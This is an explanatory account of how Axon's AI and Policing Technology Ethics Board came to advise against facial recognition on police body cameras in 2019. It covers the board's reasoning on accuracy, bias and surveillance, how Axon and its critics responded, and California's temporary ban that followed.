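# Axon's ethics board and its 2019 advice against facial recognition on police body cameras

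## Axon, body cameras and the founding of the ethics board, 2018 to early 2019

On 27 June 2019 Axon, the largest US maker of police body cameras, announced that it would not put facial recognition on the cameras, which officers wear to record encounters with the public. Axon was following the advice of its AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board, eleven outside experts who could advise the company but could not approve or block a product. The Board had found the technology too unreliable for ethical use on body cameras. Axon's commitment applied only "at this time", and The Register (2019) stressed that the company had not ruled the feature out permanently.

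### From Tasers to software

Axon, of Scottsdale, Arizona, built its business on the Taser, a weapon that immobilises people by shooting electrified probes into them. In 2017 it changed its name from Taser International and began offering police departments free one-year trials of its body cameras and Evidence.com, the online service where Axon stores the footage. Charlie Warzel reported in The New York Times that by June 2019 Axon supplied cameras and software to 47 of the 69 largest US police agencies.

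Axon said it stored more than 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes) of police photos, video and documents, according to Harwell's (2018) Washington Post article *Facial recognition may be coming to a police body camera near you*. By February 2019 the company claimed 40 petabytes, according to MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*.

Cameras were getting cheaper, and Axon was looking for revenue from its software, which police forces pay for by subscription. NPR observed in May 2018 that real-time facial recognition could help Axon sell the software. On Axon's earnings call on 7 August, an analyst asked whether the company would charge extra for the feature. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, replied that it would likely be "a premium service" (Axon, 2018).

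Facial recognition would also have been easy to distribute. Harwell pointed out that departments with Axon cameras might roll it out to their officers much like a software update, without signing a deal with another firm. Axon's decision on whether to sell the feature therefore mattered a good deal, because the company already supplied most of the country's big police agencies.

### What face matching does

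Axon distinguished three techniques that people often confuse, and the Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) used the same terms. Face detection finds that an image contains a face, without identifying it. Face re-identification finds where the same unnamed face recurs in a video. Face matching identifies a person by comparing a face with those in a database. Face matching is what people usually mean by facial recognition, and it was the subject of the dispute over Axon's cameras. Axon was openly working on detection and re-identification, mainly so that police could blur faces before releasing footage. The Board strongly supported that work because the cost of blurring by hand can keep footage from the public.

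The primer *Facial Recognition Technologies 101* explains that face-matching software first detects each face in an image, then extracts and aligns it. The software then maps the landmarks of the face and converts them into a set of numbers, which Microsoft calls a digital signature. It compares this signature with those in a database, which may hold millions of faces or only a short watch list of people the police are seeking. Each comparison yields a similarity score, and the system reports a match if the score passes a set level, called the match threshold.

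Facial recognition can go wrong in two ways. In a false positive, the system matches a person to someone else. In a false negative, it fails to match a person who is in the database. Raising the match threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software, to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database of criminal suspects, and got 28 false matches. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a confidence threshold of 80%, when the company recommended at least 95% to police. Gizmodo's *Axon CEO Says Face Recognition Isn't Accurate Enough for Body Cams Yet* pointed out that a match can have a high confidence score and still be wrong.

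On a body camera, a false positive reaches an armed officer who is standing in front of the person.

### The launch and the letter

Axon launched the Board on 26 April 2018 with a meeting at its headquarters. Axon (2018) described the Board's mission as providing "expert guidance" on its AI products, particularly their impact on communities, and promised one or two public reports a year. Smith told Harwell that Axon was not building facial recognition but had it "under active consideration". He acknowledged the potential for "bias and misuse", but thought the police were going to get such tools and would need them, because otherwise catching dangerous people would depend on chance and officers' memories.

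The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights replied the same day with its *Letter to Axon AI Ethics Board*, which made four demands. Forty-two civil rights, privacy and community groups signed it, including the ACLU and the NAACP.

The first was that the Board declare certain products "categorically unethical to deploy", above all real-time face recognition on live body camera video. The groups argued that it would chill free speech and association, especially at protests. They expected that it would never be perfectly accurate and that its error rates would differ by race and gender, so it would inevitably mark some innocent people as suspects, possibly with fatal results. They said it could also prime officers to see people as more dangerous than they are and to use more force. They wrote that no policy or safeguard could reduce these risks enough to justify Axon ever selling the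 feature.

The groups asked for a ban rather than an accuracy standard for Axon to meet because only some of their objections concerned errors. Even a system that never made a mistake would let the police identify everyone at a demonstration, and a correct match could still make an officer nervous.

Their second demand was that the Board centre its deliberations on people from heavily policed communities, including survivors of mass incarceration and police violence. They also wanted Axon to pursue every possible way of limiting unethical use by its customers. Axon could write contracts that let it withdraw a product from an agency that misused it, or refuse to sell a feature to an agency without enforceable safeguards. Finally, they asked the Board to review all of Axon's digital products, whether or not they used AI. One of their examples was Evidence.com, where careless handling of so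 much evidence would endanger the privacy of both officers and civilians.

In the NPR interview in May, Smith said that he agreed "philosophically" with the concerns, but that it was counterproductive to call a technology unethical and say that nobody should ever develop it. On misidentification, he said that an officer deciding whether to use deadly force may now have nothing to go on except personal impressions and biases, and that information from a computer could improve on that. He attributed racial disparities partly to the training data and said that Axon would look hard at the problem before deploying anything. On misuse, he said that police still need batons and guns even though some forces abuse them. These are reasonable replies to the worry about errors, but they do little to address the worry about protest, which grows as the software improves.

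By August he was more cautious. On the earnings call he said that Axon had no timeline for launching facial recognition and no team developing it, because its accuracy was not yet good enough for operational decisions. Once the technology was accurate enough and Axon understood which privacy and accountability controls would make it acceptable to the public, he said, the company "would then move into commercialization". He warned that launching too early risked "technical failures with disastrous outcomes". Axon was therefore already publicly holding back over accuracy ten months before the Board gave its advice, so the Board does not deserve sole credit for the 2019 decision.

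### How the Board worked

Axon picked the first eight members:

- Ali Farhadi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington
- Miles Brundage, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute
- Tracy Ann Kosa, a fellow at Stanford who also taught at Seattle University's law school
- Jeremy Gillula, a privacy technologist
- Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University (NYU) and director of its Policing Project, a non-profit centre that works for democratic accountability in policing
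- Jim Bueermann, president of the Police Foundation
- Vera Bumpers, chief of the Houston Metro police
- Walter McNeil, sheriff of Leon County, Florida

Gillula worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had signed the letter. EFF said in a footnote that he had joined the Board in a personal capacity and had recused himself from writing or reviewing the letter.

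In March 2019 Axon (2019) announced three more members: Kathleen O'Toole, a former Seattle police chief; Christy Lopez of Georgetown's law school; and Mecole Jordan, executive director of the United Congress of Community and Religious Organizations. The first members had suggested the later ones, and the Board ratified them. Axon had also invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups at the outset, but most declined.

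Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each full meeting, or $15,000 a year with two meetings. Some members took the meeting fee, some refused it and some gave it to charity.

People involved with the Board acknowledged that it could not stop a product. Friedman told Route Fifty, in *Artificial Intelligence for Policing Stirs Ethics Concerns* (2018), that he would have been surprised if Axon had given it that power. Gillula told MuckRock that, as far as he knew, the Board could not force anyone at Axon to do anything, and that its power was "the ability to speak".

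Board members signed limited non-disclosure agreements. They had to keep everything about a product confidential while Axon was developing it, but could discuss it freely once Axon made it public. If Axon never brought the product to production, the information stayed confidential. Members could therefore criticise a product that Axon had launched against the Board's advice, but they needed Axon's consent to tell the public about one that the Board had persuaded the company to drop. In practice, Axon seems to have been relaxed about this. The Board knew of no case in which the company had refused to let members share information with the press.

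At its first meeting the Board also established six operating principles, in the form of commitments by Axon. The first was that Axon would let the Board discuss any product that raised ethical concerns before launching it. The other five dealt with information. Axon would tell the Board:

- what tools it was building for oversight of its products in the field
- how its algorithms worked and how people might misuse them
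- what data it had trained them on, and with what biases
- what inputs each algorithm used
- how it protected security and privacy

None of the six obliged Axon to follow the advice it received. In 2022, Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues accused the company, in *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*, of bypassing even its duty to consult.

Two ombudspeople heard ethical concerns from Axon's employees. Mike Wagers, the company's liaison with the Board, worked outside the AI team's chain of command. Kosa served as the Board's ombudsperson.

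By April 2019 the Board had met three times, in Scottsdale, New York and Seattle, usually over two days. Smith and other Axon staff regularly attended and joined in the discussion. The early meetings frustrated some members because Axon's presentations left little time for debate, and members once learned of a product shortly before the meeting where they were to discuss it. The Board attributed these problems to inexperience rather than ill intent. After the second meeting Axon began sending briefings in advance, and a subcommittee on facial recognition discussed the subject by telephone between meetings.

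Axon also asked the Policing Project to staff the Board. The centre's staff, who did not work for Axon, drafted the agendas, ran the discussions and prepared the first report. Axon paid the centre $20,000 towards its expenses, and the centre's director held a seat on the Board.

The Board recommended early on that Axon's AI developers take the kind of bias training that police officers take, and Axon scheduled a full day of it for May 2019. A day of training costs little, so this was weak evidence of how Axon would treat advice that would reduce its sales.

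### Membership, secrecy and power

Harlan Yu, executive director of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and social justice, complained to Route Fifty in April 2018 that nobody on the Board directly represented the people whom Axon's products affect most. The coalition had written that an ethics process without those voices at its centre "will have no legitimacy". The Board conceded part of this in its 2019 report, saying that its membership was less diverse than it should be and that it regretted that so many of the invited advocates had stayed away. By then it had at least one member from affected communities, which was still less than the coalition had asked for.

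The non-disclosure agreements had deterred some of those advocates. The Board replied that the agreements had helped members talk frankly with Axon's engineers and had not stopped them from speaking publicly about the company. It added that Axon had always supplied the information the Board requested. Outsiders had to take much of this on trust because the agreements also covered those conversations.

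Laura Moy, deputy director of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, which had signed the letter, found it very difficult to tell whether the Board would have the power to limit what Axon developed. It had no formal power to do so. Friedman's defence was instead that Axon had sought advice before entering a risky field, while other vendors were "rushing ahead" without such conversations. He added that the members did not intend to endorse anything the company did.

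The Board declined the coalition's demand that it review everything Axon sold, because it lacked the time and expertise, and focused mainly on AI. It leaned towards the coalition on another demand, which concerned misuse by customers. Axon had maintained in early meetings that it could not dictate how police forces used its products, but the Board repeatedly pointed out that the company already controlled some aspects of their use.

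Meanwhile, the subcommittee was examining hypothetical uses of face matching, and Axon told MuckRock that it was researching "whether and how" to introduce the technology. In April 2019 the Financial Times reported on three Axon patent filings, which included matching faces to police databases. In Biometric Update's *Axon says facial biometric software for police body and vehicle cameras*, a company spokesperson replied that Axon was building no such tool and that not all of the patents reflected current development. Moji Solgi, Axon's director of AI, said the company would not consider developing facial recognition until the Board had reported.

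## The June 2019 report and its reasoning

The Axon AI Ethics Board spent more time on facial recognition in its first year than on any other technology, and its June 2019 report was its first public position on any technology. The members read outside research and questioned Axon's engineers about what the cameras could do. They then worked through three hypothetical uses of facial recognition, using a method they had written for judging any new police product. The full Board agreed to the result.

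### The framework

The method compares benefits with costs in four steps:

1. Describe the use case, without settling the details of the product.
2. Assess the likely benefits, including unintended ones.
3. Assess the likely costs, including unintended ones.
4. Look for a design that increases the benefits and reduces the costs, and return to the earlier steps if the design changes them.

The same software can look for a missing child or a protester, so the Board judged one purpose at a time.

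In step two, the Board asked what problem the product would solve, how large that problem was, how certain the product was to help, and what people might do to evade it. The Board wanted the product to serve a public safety goal and did not accept "law enforcement needs" as an end in themselves, because it regarded the community as Axon's real customer.

If nobody could name a meaningful benefit, the Board could stop evaluating a use case, because there was nothing to weigh against the harms. Some of its discussions did end at this step. Considering benefits before harms also guards against a common habit in product development, where engineers fix one objection after another until a product looks acceptable, although nobody has shown a need for it.

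The framework's questions about harms covered privacy, legal rights and whether the product would lead to more stops, fines and arrests. On bias, the Board distinguished disparities that come from a product's design, such as training software on unrepresentative faces, from those that come from its use, such as police using an accurate tool mainly on one group. The Board also asked how the rest of the industry would respond to Axon's example. It did not think an answer could be calculated from the framework, and accepted that reasonable people might use it and still disagree.

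### Three use cases

The Board and Axon's staff chose three uses that they expected to be less controversial than most. Axon was not necessarily planning any of them. All three proved harder to judge than they looked, and the Board gave none of them a simple yes or no.

In the first scenario, an officer stops a driver who has forgotten her licence and scans her face to confirm who she is. The Board saw great potential benefit in sparing people a trip to the police station, but did not know how often officers make such trips. Its police members learned informally that the situation might be fairly common. The Board wanted firmer evidence and an account of how officers already deal with the problem.

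Members considered allowing the scan only if the driver consented. They doubted this would solve the problem, because people do not always feel free to refuse a police officer. They cited an analysis of 18 million traffic stops in North Carolina, which found that officers were twice as likely to conduct consent searches of black men as of white men.

The second use was finding missing people, such as a parent with dementia, whose families had voluntarily added them to the system. The Board found this use the most compelling. Its main doubt was whether the police or a third party should hold the registry. It did not elaborate, but one obvious worry is that police who hold the photographs could search them for other purposes.

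The third was a "most wanted" list, a small set of people the local police had chosen. The Board could see the benefit of finding the most serious violent offenders. However, the great majority of open warrants in the United States are for minor offences. In early 2019 New Jersey's Supreme Court dismissed nearly 790,000 old warrants for offences such as speeding and illegal parking. Warrants are also unevenly spread. In Ferguson, Missouri, 92% of the warrants the municipal court issued in 2013 were in cases against African Americans. If a "most wanted" list grew to include everyone with an open warrant, the cameras would mostly find people wanted for minor offences.

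Two of the report's six conclusions came out of these discussions. One was that companies should develop facial recognition products only if there is evidence of a benefit, and that there is no need to discuss costs or adoption until that benefit is clear. The Board thought that software had great potential to outperform human memory, much as Smith had argued, and that the question to ask of any police tool is "compared to what?" But it wanted real-world evidence that the problem existed, and on what scale.

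The other conclusion was that any assessment must consider how policing really works, including the use of consent and warrants, and what the equipment can do. The Board's example of an equipment limit was the body camera's battery, which could not power continuous face scanning through a whole shift, so an officer would probably have to start each scan. Designers could add a control at that point, such as requiring the officer to state the reason for the scan aloud or get a supervisor's approval. The Board recognised that the hardware would change, and better batteries would remove any safeguard that depended on this limit.

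### Why "99% accurate" means little

The conclusion that settled the matter in 2019 was that facial recognition was not reliable enough for ethical use on body cameras. People often described the technology as 99% accurate, or gave some similar figure. The Board called such claims meaningless unless they came with the conditions of the test:

- whether the camera was moving
- how far away the face was, and at what angle
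- how good the light was
- what hardware ran the software

Accuracy of 99.9% might be easy to reach in ideal conditions, but police work almost never provides them. The Board allowed that booking might be an exception, when police compare a person's face with existing mugshots.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already shown how much filming conditions affect facial recognition. Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017), in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, tested 36 algorithms from 16 suppliers on video of people who were not posing and mostly did not notice the cameras. Such people move, look away and pass behind one another, and video compression removes detail from their faces. ID Tech Wire reported that even the most accurate algorithms identified people from about 60% to more than 99% of the time, depending on the test.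 The cameras were at least fixed in place, whereas body cameras, which the study excluded, move with the officer.

The Board wrote that it understood face matching on body cameras to perform "quite poorly", with too many false positives and false negatives. Its report gave no measured error rates of its own for readers to check, but the NIST results made the claim plausible.

A single accuracy figure also does not show which kind of error the system makes. The Board therefore concluded that people should discuss false positive and false negative rates instead, and that the tolerable balance between them depends on the use case. In a search for a missing person with dementia, a false positive may mean only that an officer approaches the wrong person, while a false negative may leave someone lost, so there are good arguments for a low match threshold. With a "most wanted" list, a false positive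 may lead an officer to expect danger from an innocent person, which is a reason to set a high threshold.

### An illustrative example

An example with invented numbers shows why small error rates matter. Suppose cameras scan 1,000 faces, one of which belongs to a person on the watch list, and the system finds listed people 90% of the time.

| False positive rate | Expected true matches | Expected false alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
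|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | about 1 | about 47% |
| 1% | 0.9 | about 10 | about 8% |

The second system correctly classifies roughly 99% of the faces it scans, but eleven out of twelve alerts point to the wrong person. Almost everyone who walks past is innocent, so even a low error rate among them produces more alerts than the one person on the list does.

Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray studied six police trials of live facial recognition in London for the University of Essex's Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project. Davies (2019) reported that they could confirm only eight of the system's 42 matches with "absolute confidence". Some of the other 34 may also have been correct.

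The 2017 NIST study had concluded from this arithmetic that if people on the watch list appear too rarely, that is a reason not to deploy the system, unless missing one of them would do great harm. It had also concluded that people must review the matches from any watch list, although reviewers make mistakes too. With a body camera, the reviewer might well be the officer already facing the person.

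Now suppose that 800 of the 1,000 people belong to a group with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the other 200 to a group with a rate of 1%. On average, the larger group would receive 0.8 false alarms and the smaller group 2. A fifth of the people would therefore receive about 70% of the false alarms, even though the overall false positive rate is only 0.28%. If the police also scanned members of the smaller group twice as often, each of them would face twenty times the risk of a false alarm that a member of the larger group faces.

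The Board wrote that facial recognition performed worse on people of colour than on white people, on women than on men, and on young people than on older ones. It called such disparities "a complete non-starter" and blamed them partly on unrepresentative training data. The Board argued that American policing already had racial disparities, and that a tool that made them worse should not be used until its performance was close to equal across groups.

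Even if error rates were equal, however, people in a group that police scan twice as often would each get twice as many false alarms, on average. Better training data can correct disparities caused by the system's design, but it doesn't change whom officers choose to scan.

### The evidence on bias in 2018 and 2019

Two studies from this period measured software from 2017 to 2019, so their results are out of date, but they show what the Board and its critics could know at the time.

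For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They grouped the faces by gender and skin type, then ran them through commercial software that labels a face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The error rates ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and from 0.0% to 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The portraits were posed and mostly well lit, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected more errors on everyday images.

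Their study tested gender classification, which sorts a single face into a category, not face matching. The civil rights coalition had acknowledged this distinction when it cited the study, describing gender classification as far simpler than face recognition, but many others ignored the distinction. The finding about gender classification held up in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), where three classifiers were again least accurate on African-American women.

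Direct evidence on face matching came six months after the Board's report. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were mugshots, visa and immigration photographs, and pictures taken at border crossings.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. When the software compared one photograph with another, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters, though the study did not investigate causes. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. The same match threshold usually applies to everyone, so a group whose members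 get higher similarity scores with one another also gets more false matches.

This strongly supported the Board on false positives. The results on false negatives were less consistent than its report had suggested. The differences were smaller, often below a factor of three, and black people had the lowest rates in the American mugshots. In the lower-quality border photographs, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Body camera images are probably more like the border photographs, so the Board may have been right about body cameras, but the pattern did not hold for all types of photograph.

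In the tests closest to a police watch list, which searched for one face in a large database, many algorithms produced more false positives for black women. Others showed no detectable differences between groups, and NIST noted that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. This supports the view that developers can correct the disparity, but the study used no surveillance video, so it does not show that they could do so on a body camera.

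The same tests showed that a strict threshold can make an algorithm miss more matches. When one algorithm's threshold was set to allow only one false positive in 10,000 searches, it missed half of the people who were in the database.

### A restricted product and a public decision

The Board's remaining conclusions concerned problems that better software would not fix. It refused to endorse any facial recognition that customers could completely customise. A police force might buy a tool for finding missing people and then use it on protesters or petty offenders. The Board thought police agencies were too numerous, and had too long a history of using new technology irresponsibly, to be trusted with an open platform. It could imagine approving only a specific product whose uses the company had limited before sale.

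Some of those limits could be technical. Axon could prevent customers from altering a camera to run a less accurate or more biased algorithm. The Board also preferred what it called a Snapchat model, after the app whose messages disappear, in which the camera would use an image for a single search and not keep it.

The Board called on federal, state and local governments to set rules because it did not expect companies to regulate themselves entirely. It thought courts were too slow to do this alone. It also thought warrants would not be enough, because a judge could not sensibly authorise scanning everyone who passes a camera in the way they can authorise a search for one suspect.

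The Board also concluded that no jurisdiction should adopt facial recognition without an open, democratic process in which the public could object. One reason was that some choices have no technical answer, such as whether police should search mugshots or driving licence photographs. Mugshots make a smaller database, which limits the tool's power, but they reproduce past inequities in whom the police arrested. Licence photographs spread the burden more evenly by exposing almost every driver to a search.

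The size of the database affects errors as well. Grother and colleagues give a rough formula for this in their 2019 study:

false match rate per comparison = false positive rate per search ÷ number of people in the database

To keep false positives at 0.1% of searches, a system with a watch list of 50 people must make no more than one false match in 50,000 comparisons. With a million licence photographs, the limit is one in a billion. At the time, police officials often made this choice with little public input. The Board wanted institutions other than the police to take part, though it did not insist on a public vote.

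### "Not yet" and "never"

The Board made seven recommendations to Axon:

- Respond publicly to the report.
- Commit to not developing face matching products, whether for body cameras or for Evidence.com.
- Publish more detail about its work on facial recognition so far and its current plans.
- Invest in research with independent experts, so that training data are representative and algorithms work equally well for different groups.
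- Keep to the operating principles, and involve the Board at the earliest possible stage of new products.
- Work with the Board on products that make policing more transparent, for example by creating audit trails.
- Build the framework into the company's own procedures, with checklists for engineers and product managers.

The second was the most demanding. It covered development as well as sales, and stored footage as well as cameras, so it was broader than the commitment Axon announced. It is also in some tension with the fourth, because research that makes face matching fairer also brings a product closer to release. The Board replied that it did not assume Axon would ever use the technology, but that many companies and police forces were already using it.

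The Board advised against facial recognition on body cameras for the time being, whereas the coalition had ruled it out permanently. The Board's minimum conditions for reconsidering whether it could ever be ethical were far greater accuracy and equal performance across groups, but meeting them would not settle the question. In the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*, Friedman likewise said that police could not risk the technology "until we address and mitigate these challenges".

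Some of the Board's concerns would remain even if those conditions were met. It warned that even an accurate and fair facial recognition system would let governments learn which doctors people visit, where their children play and what meetings they attend. That argument could have supported a permanent ban, but the Board chose not to say whether some uses might become acceptable in time.

The report did not define when "not yet" would end. It called for software that "performs equally well" in one passage and for "something approaching parity" in another, and it set no error rate or test. Grother and colleagues observed that nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference between groups for any biometric system, so the report had no ready standard to adopt. Without one, Axon and the Board could each decide for themselves when the technology was good enough to discuss again.

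## Axon's answer and the critics' response in 2019

Axon replied the day the Board's report came out, in a statement titled "The Future of Face Matching at Axon and AI Ethics Board Report". Smith wrote that the technology raised "serious ethical concerns" and that body cameras had technical limits. Axon therefore "will not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time" (quoted in AFP, *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment*, 2019).

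### What Axon promised

The commitment was narrower than the Board's request in several ways.

| What the Board asked for | What Axon promised |
|---|---|
| A public response | Smith's statement, the same day |
| No development of face matching products | No commercialisation "at this time", while research continued |
| The same restraint for Evidence.com | A commitment that named only body cameras |
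| More public detail about its face recognition work | Updates on its research for the Board |
| Investment, with independent researchers, in representative data and equal performance | Research that would include "evaluating ways to de-bias algorithms" |

The Policing Project announced that the Board had called on Axon not to develop face matching products and that Axon had "agreed to this and other recommendations". Axon's own wording was weaker. When Vice asked for comment for its article *Police Body Cam Company Says it Won't Use Facial Recognition (For Now)*, the company repeated the language of its press release.

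In June 2019 the difference had little practical effect, because Axon had told the Board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product. But Axon could later build and test such a product, or sell one for stored footage, without breaking its commitment. Its promise to keep the Board informed was also a poor substitute for public disclosure, because members had signed non-disclosure agreements that covered products in development.

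Axon continued its work on face detection and re-identification. In May 2019 it had released Redaction Assistant, a tool for blurring footage, but it had not yet put re-identification into any product. The Register described another use for detection, drawing boxes around faces and helping officers follow people across a scene. The Board supported the redaction work but noted that engineers retain what they learn from this research and could adapt it to other uses.

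An Axon spokesperson confirmed to Warzel that police could still match faces by downloading footage from Axon's cameras and running it through another company's software, such as Amazon's Rekognition. Eric Piza of the John Jay College of Criminal Justice thought the effort would deter some departments. If six officers respond to a scene, he said, that means hours of work and the cost of another service. Law Officer's *Axon bans the use of facial recognition systems on its devices* (2019) included both remarks. Piza's point is plausible for routine incidents but less reassuring for a large protest, where police might think the work worthwhile.

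### How Axon and the Board explained the decision

Smith had told Quartz in May that Axon had "paused" until it understood how to proceed, and that competitors such as Motorola already sold facial recognition to police. After the announcement, Wagers, the company's liaison with the Board, said the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. He added that "just because you could deploy a certain technology does not make it right", according to BTPM NPR's *Major Police Body Camera Manufacturer Rejects Facial Recognition Software* (2019).

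Harlan Yu of Upturn had said almost the same thing in 2018, when he explained why the civil rights coalition wanted to draw "a bright ethical line". Stanford CIS's *Axon's police body cams could be getting an AI upgrade* includes his remarks. Yu wanted a line that Axon would never cross. Wagers said that Axon would not go ahead "until the board has had a chance to deliberate around the ethical framework", and the next meeting was due in September. Read literally, Wagers promised only to wait for a discussion, so Axon could have kept the promise and still ignored the Board's conclusions.

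Friedman told NPR that the Board's conclusions were unanimous, although its members ranged from police chiefs to privacy advocates. He hoped Axon's decision would set a precedent for an industry he described to Warzel as in "a race to the bottom". He also told Warzel that the technology was not accurate enough and that "until that's fixed we don't need to say another word". He thought fixing it could take years.

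### Whether accuracy was the right objection

Several civil liberties groups welcomed the decision but rejected the main reason for it. The London-based group Privacy International argued in *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* that even an accurate system would turn a tool for holding police to account into one for mass surveillance. People cannot easily hide their faces, and they do not expect an encounter with an officer to end in a biometric record. If they thought police cameras could identify them, some would stay away from demonstrations, and some would not go to the police for help. In *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*, Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, likewise called face surveillance "fundamentally incompatible with body cameras — regardless of its accuracy".

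The Board shared the worry about surveillance, but it treated reliability as a precondition for using facial recognition and left the larger question about surveillance for later. It had not endorsed using the technology once it became reliable, and Friedman's remark to Warzel reflects the same reasoning.

This approach let police chiefs and privacy advocates agree that the software was bad, when they might never have agreed on a permanent ban. Its weakness was that engineers could expect to fix the software's flaws, and a company that had accepted only the argument about accuracy could regard the matter as closed once the error rates fell. Smith told Wired that problems with accuracy and bias "will get solved over time", a remark that Privacy International quoted with some unease.

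Privacy International's case is strongest against cameras that scan everyone who passes, and weaker against a camera that an officer switches on to look for a missing person and that deletes the image after one search. Its case covers that use only if police would expand it, which the Board also feared, or if people would change their behaviour out of fear anyway. The second argument has some force, because passers-by cannot see which list a camera is searching or what it deletes, but Privacy International did not estimate how many people would change their behaviour.

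The group also objected to the research the Board had recommended. It doubted that facial recognition could ever be free of errors, and argued that attempts to perfect it would harm the vulnerable people the police tried it on. Laboratory tests with volunteers would avoid much of this problem, but the Board itself had insisted that accuracy in ideal conditions is a poor guide to accuracy with a moving camera in poor light, so somebody would eventually have to test the software on the street.

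### Objections from the police side

Few people in policing publicly criticized the decision. Law Officer, a magazine owned and run by police officers, asked whether Axon had "yielded to politics" and whether other suppliers might now take its place.

The timing gives the suspicion some support. In May, San Francisco had banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition, and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a ban on the day of Axon's announcement, as Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It* noted. But in August 2018, well before either vote, Smith had told investors that the software was not accurate enough. Politics may have made the decision easier to announce, but it does not explain why Axon had held back on the software until then.

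The worry about competitors was more substantial. Motorola and other companies were still free to offer facial recognition, and police departments did want it, as Smith (2025) recalled in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* when Axon resumed work on it. Piza praised Axon for putting privacy above short-term profit.

### Restraint or reputation

The critics also disagreed with Axon about who should make such decisions. Smith argued in his statement that technology was moving much faster than legislatures and courts, so technology leaders had to work hard to understand its ethical and legal implications. EFF quoted that passage but wrote that federal and state laws should ban biometric technology on body cameras altogether, since Axon had left itself free to add facial recognition later. Jake Laperruque of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog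 group, told BTPM NPR that nobody could expect Axon to stick to its pledge or other vendors to follow it. Vice pointed out that the new city bans applied only to public bodies, so a company that regulated itself could keep its options open.

The Board agreed with much of this. Its report had already called for legislation but had not endorsed a particular bill. The Board described ethics boards as an experiment and thought companies had to govern themselves to some degree because lawmakers were slow.

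It is hard to tell from the events of 2019 whether the Board restrained Axon or mainly improved its reputation. The Board believed that its deliberations had changed which products Axon developed and how it designed them, but confidentiality prevented outsiders from checking most of that. Axon had already paused on facial recognition before the advice arrived, so the decision did not test whether the Board could stop something the company was determined to sell. The Board did add a public list of reasons and conditions, which would make a quiet reversal more embarrassing for Axon.

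Axon gained some credit. In his statement, Smith called the Board part of "an ethical roadmap that we hope other companies can emulate". In November 2019 *Axon Case Study*, a profile from CSAIL Alliances, the industry programme of MIT's computer science laboratory, quoted an Axon representative who cited the Board's report and welcomed the chance to present the company's efforts to the laboratory and other firms. Axon's good reputation is not evidence that it acted in bad faith, and companies have less reason to show restraint if they get no credit for it. Xconomy observed that the Board was not fully independent, but contrasted Axon with Amazon, which was resisting shareholders' demands for an independent commission on Rekognition's effect on civil rights.

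Google's ethics council provided a sharper contrast. On 26 March 2019 the company announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

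Axon's Board had also faced protests about its membership on its first day, and it had no more formal power than Google's council. But Axon kept it going, added members and answered its questions, and after a year the Board produced specific public advice that the company largely accepted. That is a real achievement compared with Google's council, but the standard is low because that council lasted only nine days. One difference was that Google's own staff opposed its council and could make it very awkward to keep, while most of the people who objected to Axon's Board worked outside the company.

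### California's temporary ban

The California legislature was already considering the law that EFF and the ACLU wanted. Phil Ting, a member of the Assembly, had introduced AB 1215, an ACLU-sponsored bill against biometric surveillance on police body cameras. The Assembly had passed it in May 2019, and Cagle urged legislators to heed Axon's "warning". The California State Sheriffs' Association was among the law enforcement groups that opposed it, according to TurnTo23's *California bill looks to ban facial recognition software from police body cameras*. The governor signed the bill on 8 October.

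Under California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1215* (2019), no police agency or officer in the state could install, activate or use a biometric surveillance system in connection with an officer's camera or the data it collected. This closed most of the gaps in Axon's pledge:

- It covered stored footage as well as live video.
- It applied whichever company had made the camera.
- Police could not ask another agency or an outside company to run the search for them.
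- Anyone could ask a court to declare that an agency had broken the law, or to order it to stop.

The law restricted police but not manufacturers, so Axon could still develop the technology and sell it elsewhere. The law also let police use software to blur faces before releasing a recording, as long as the process kept no biometric data. They could also use mobile fingerprint scanners on lawfully detained people who had no identification.

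The legislature cited the misidentification of women, young people and people of colour as a reason for the ban. It also found that facial recognition amounted to making everyone show a photo identity card at all times, and that it would turn body cameras into "roving surveillance systems". These surveillance objections apply however accurate the software becomes, but the ban was temporary and ended on 1 January 2023.

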